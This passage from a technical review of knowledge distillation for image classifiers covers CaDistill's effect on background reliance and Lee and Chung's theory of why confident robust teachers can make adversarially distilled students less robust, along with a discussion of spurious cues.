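| Distillation of unmodified diffusion features | 88.0% | 80.6% | 7.4 |
| CaDistill with ordinary generated samples | 89.0% | 82.6% | 6.4 |
| CaDistill with canonical samples | 89.0% | 83.6% | 5.4 |

Samples that the diffusion model generates with stronger guidance towards the class, without removing any directions, account for 1.5 points of the 2.5-point improvement on random backgrounds. The canonical samples add the other point, though the size of that gain is uncertain because the published table has no error bars. The test still measures background reliance more directly than the tests for DAFT or the early-checkpoint method.

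The student's accuracy under one standard attack also rose, from 15.6% to 21.9% on ImageNet, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. So a student can become somewhat more robust without a robust teacher. The experiment does not show whether this robustness is related to the lower reliance on backgrounds.

Keeping the class fixed may also preserve a spurious cue. If the diffusion model has learned to associate tench with an angler's hands, the request for "tench" may keep the hands in the image. The student would then learn the hands as part of the class.

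### When a robust teacher makes the student worse

The studies by Chormai, Boland, Raza and Xu and their colleagues all use teachers without adversarial training. Fully robust teachers are common in *adversarial distillation*, which trains a student on perturbed images to match a robust teacher so that the student becomes robust too. However, a more robust teacher does not always produce a more robust student. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) offer an explanation based on features that the teacher can represent but the student cannot.

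They first looked for training images that robust networks consistently get wrong. For each architecture, they trained 60 networks using six methods and ten random seeds. All 60 of the small MobileNet-V2 networks misclassified the same 8,979 images, while all 60 of the much larger WideResNet-34-10 networks misclassified the same 1,559. Many of these images are therefore unlearnable only for small networks.

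Their theoretical model has two classes, $y = \pm 1$, and divides each image into patches. One patch contains the signal, which is $\alpha y u$ in learnable images and $\alpha y v$ in unlearnable ones, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions and $\alpha$ is the signal's strength. The other patches contain random noise. The student's output simplifies to

$$f_S(x) = \sum_r \sum_p \langle w_r, x_p\rangle^3 ,$$

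where $x_p$ is a patch and each weight vector $w_r$ has to be perpendicular to $v$. The student therefore cannot detect $v$, however long it trains.

Both teachers classify the learnable images confidently. The "good" teacher cannot detect $v$ either, so it gives each class a probability of one half on unlearnable images. The "bad" teacher can detect $v$, so it is confident and correct on these images too, which makes it the better classifier.

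With $\sigma$ for the logistic function and $\tilde x$ for the perturbed image, the student's loss is

$$\sigma(y f_T(x))\,\log\big(1+e^{-y f_S(\tilde x)}\big) + \sigma(-y f_T(x))\,\log\big(1+e^{\,y f_S(\tilde x)}\big).$$

The slope of the loss with respect to the student's margin $m = y f_S(\tilde x)$ is $\sigma(m) - \sigma(y f_T(x))$. On an unlearnable image the student starts near $m = 0$. With the good teacher the slope is $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, so the image has no effect on training. If the bad teacher's margin is 5, the slope is $0.5 - 0.993 \approx -0.49$, which pushes the student's margin up. Because the student cannot use $v$, it can raise its margin only by memorising the noise in that image.

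Lee and Chung prove that this memorised noise eventually overpowers the signal the student has learned, making the student less robust on new images. An uncertain teacher prevents this. In experiments on real images, they found that a teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images strongly indicated how robust its student would become. They recommend choosing teachers by this measure.

They call the memorised noise "spurious", but it is unique to each image, unlike a spurious feature such as a bird feeder, which recurs across images. The formula for the slope does suggest that the loss might also encourage reliance on shared cues. If a teacher is confident about an ImageNet picture of a puck and the student cannot detect the puck, the loss would reward the student for using the ice hockey players. The players appear in many pictures, so they should be easier to learn than noise that appears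 in only one.

But this remedy may not work for spurious cues. Memorised noise does not help on new images, so it lowers test accuracy and shows up in Lee and Chung's measurements. Using hockey players to recognise pucks, however, would raise accuracy on ordinary test images. Choosing a teacher by its student's score on those images could therefore select one that passes the cue on. An uncertain teacher would reduce the pressure on the student to use the players, but would not help it recognise a puck.

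DAFT treats difficult images in almost the opposite way. When its robust final layer misclassifies an image, the student learns from the ordinary layer, which may be confident because of a shortcut. This switch raised the ResNet-50's average accuracy by about 0.9 points. The two results are compatible because DAFT's student trains on unperturbed images and is tested without attacks. One could test whether the switch also passes on spurious features by training students with and without it and comparing their spurious prediction rates on Spurious ImageNet.
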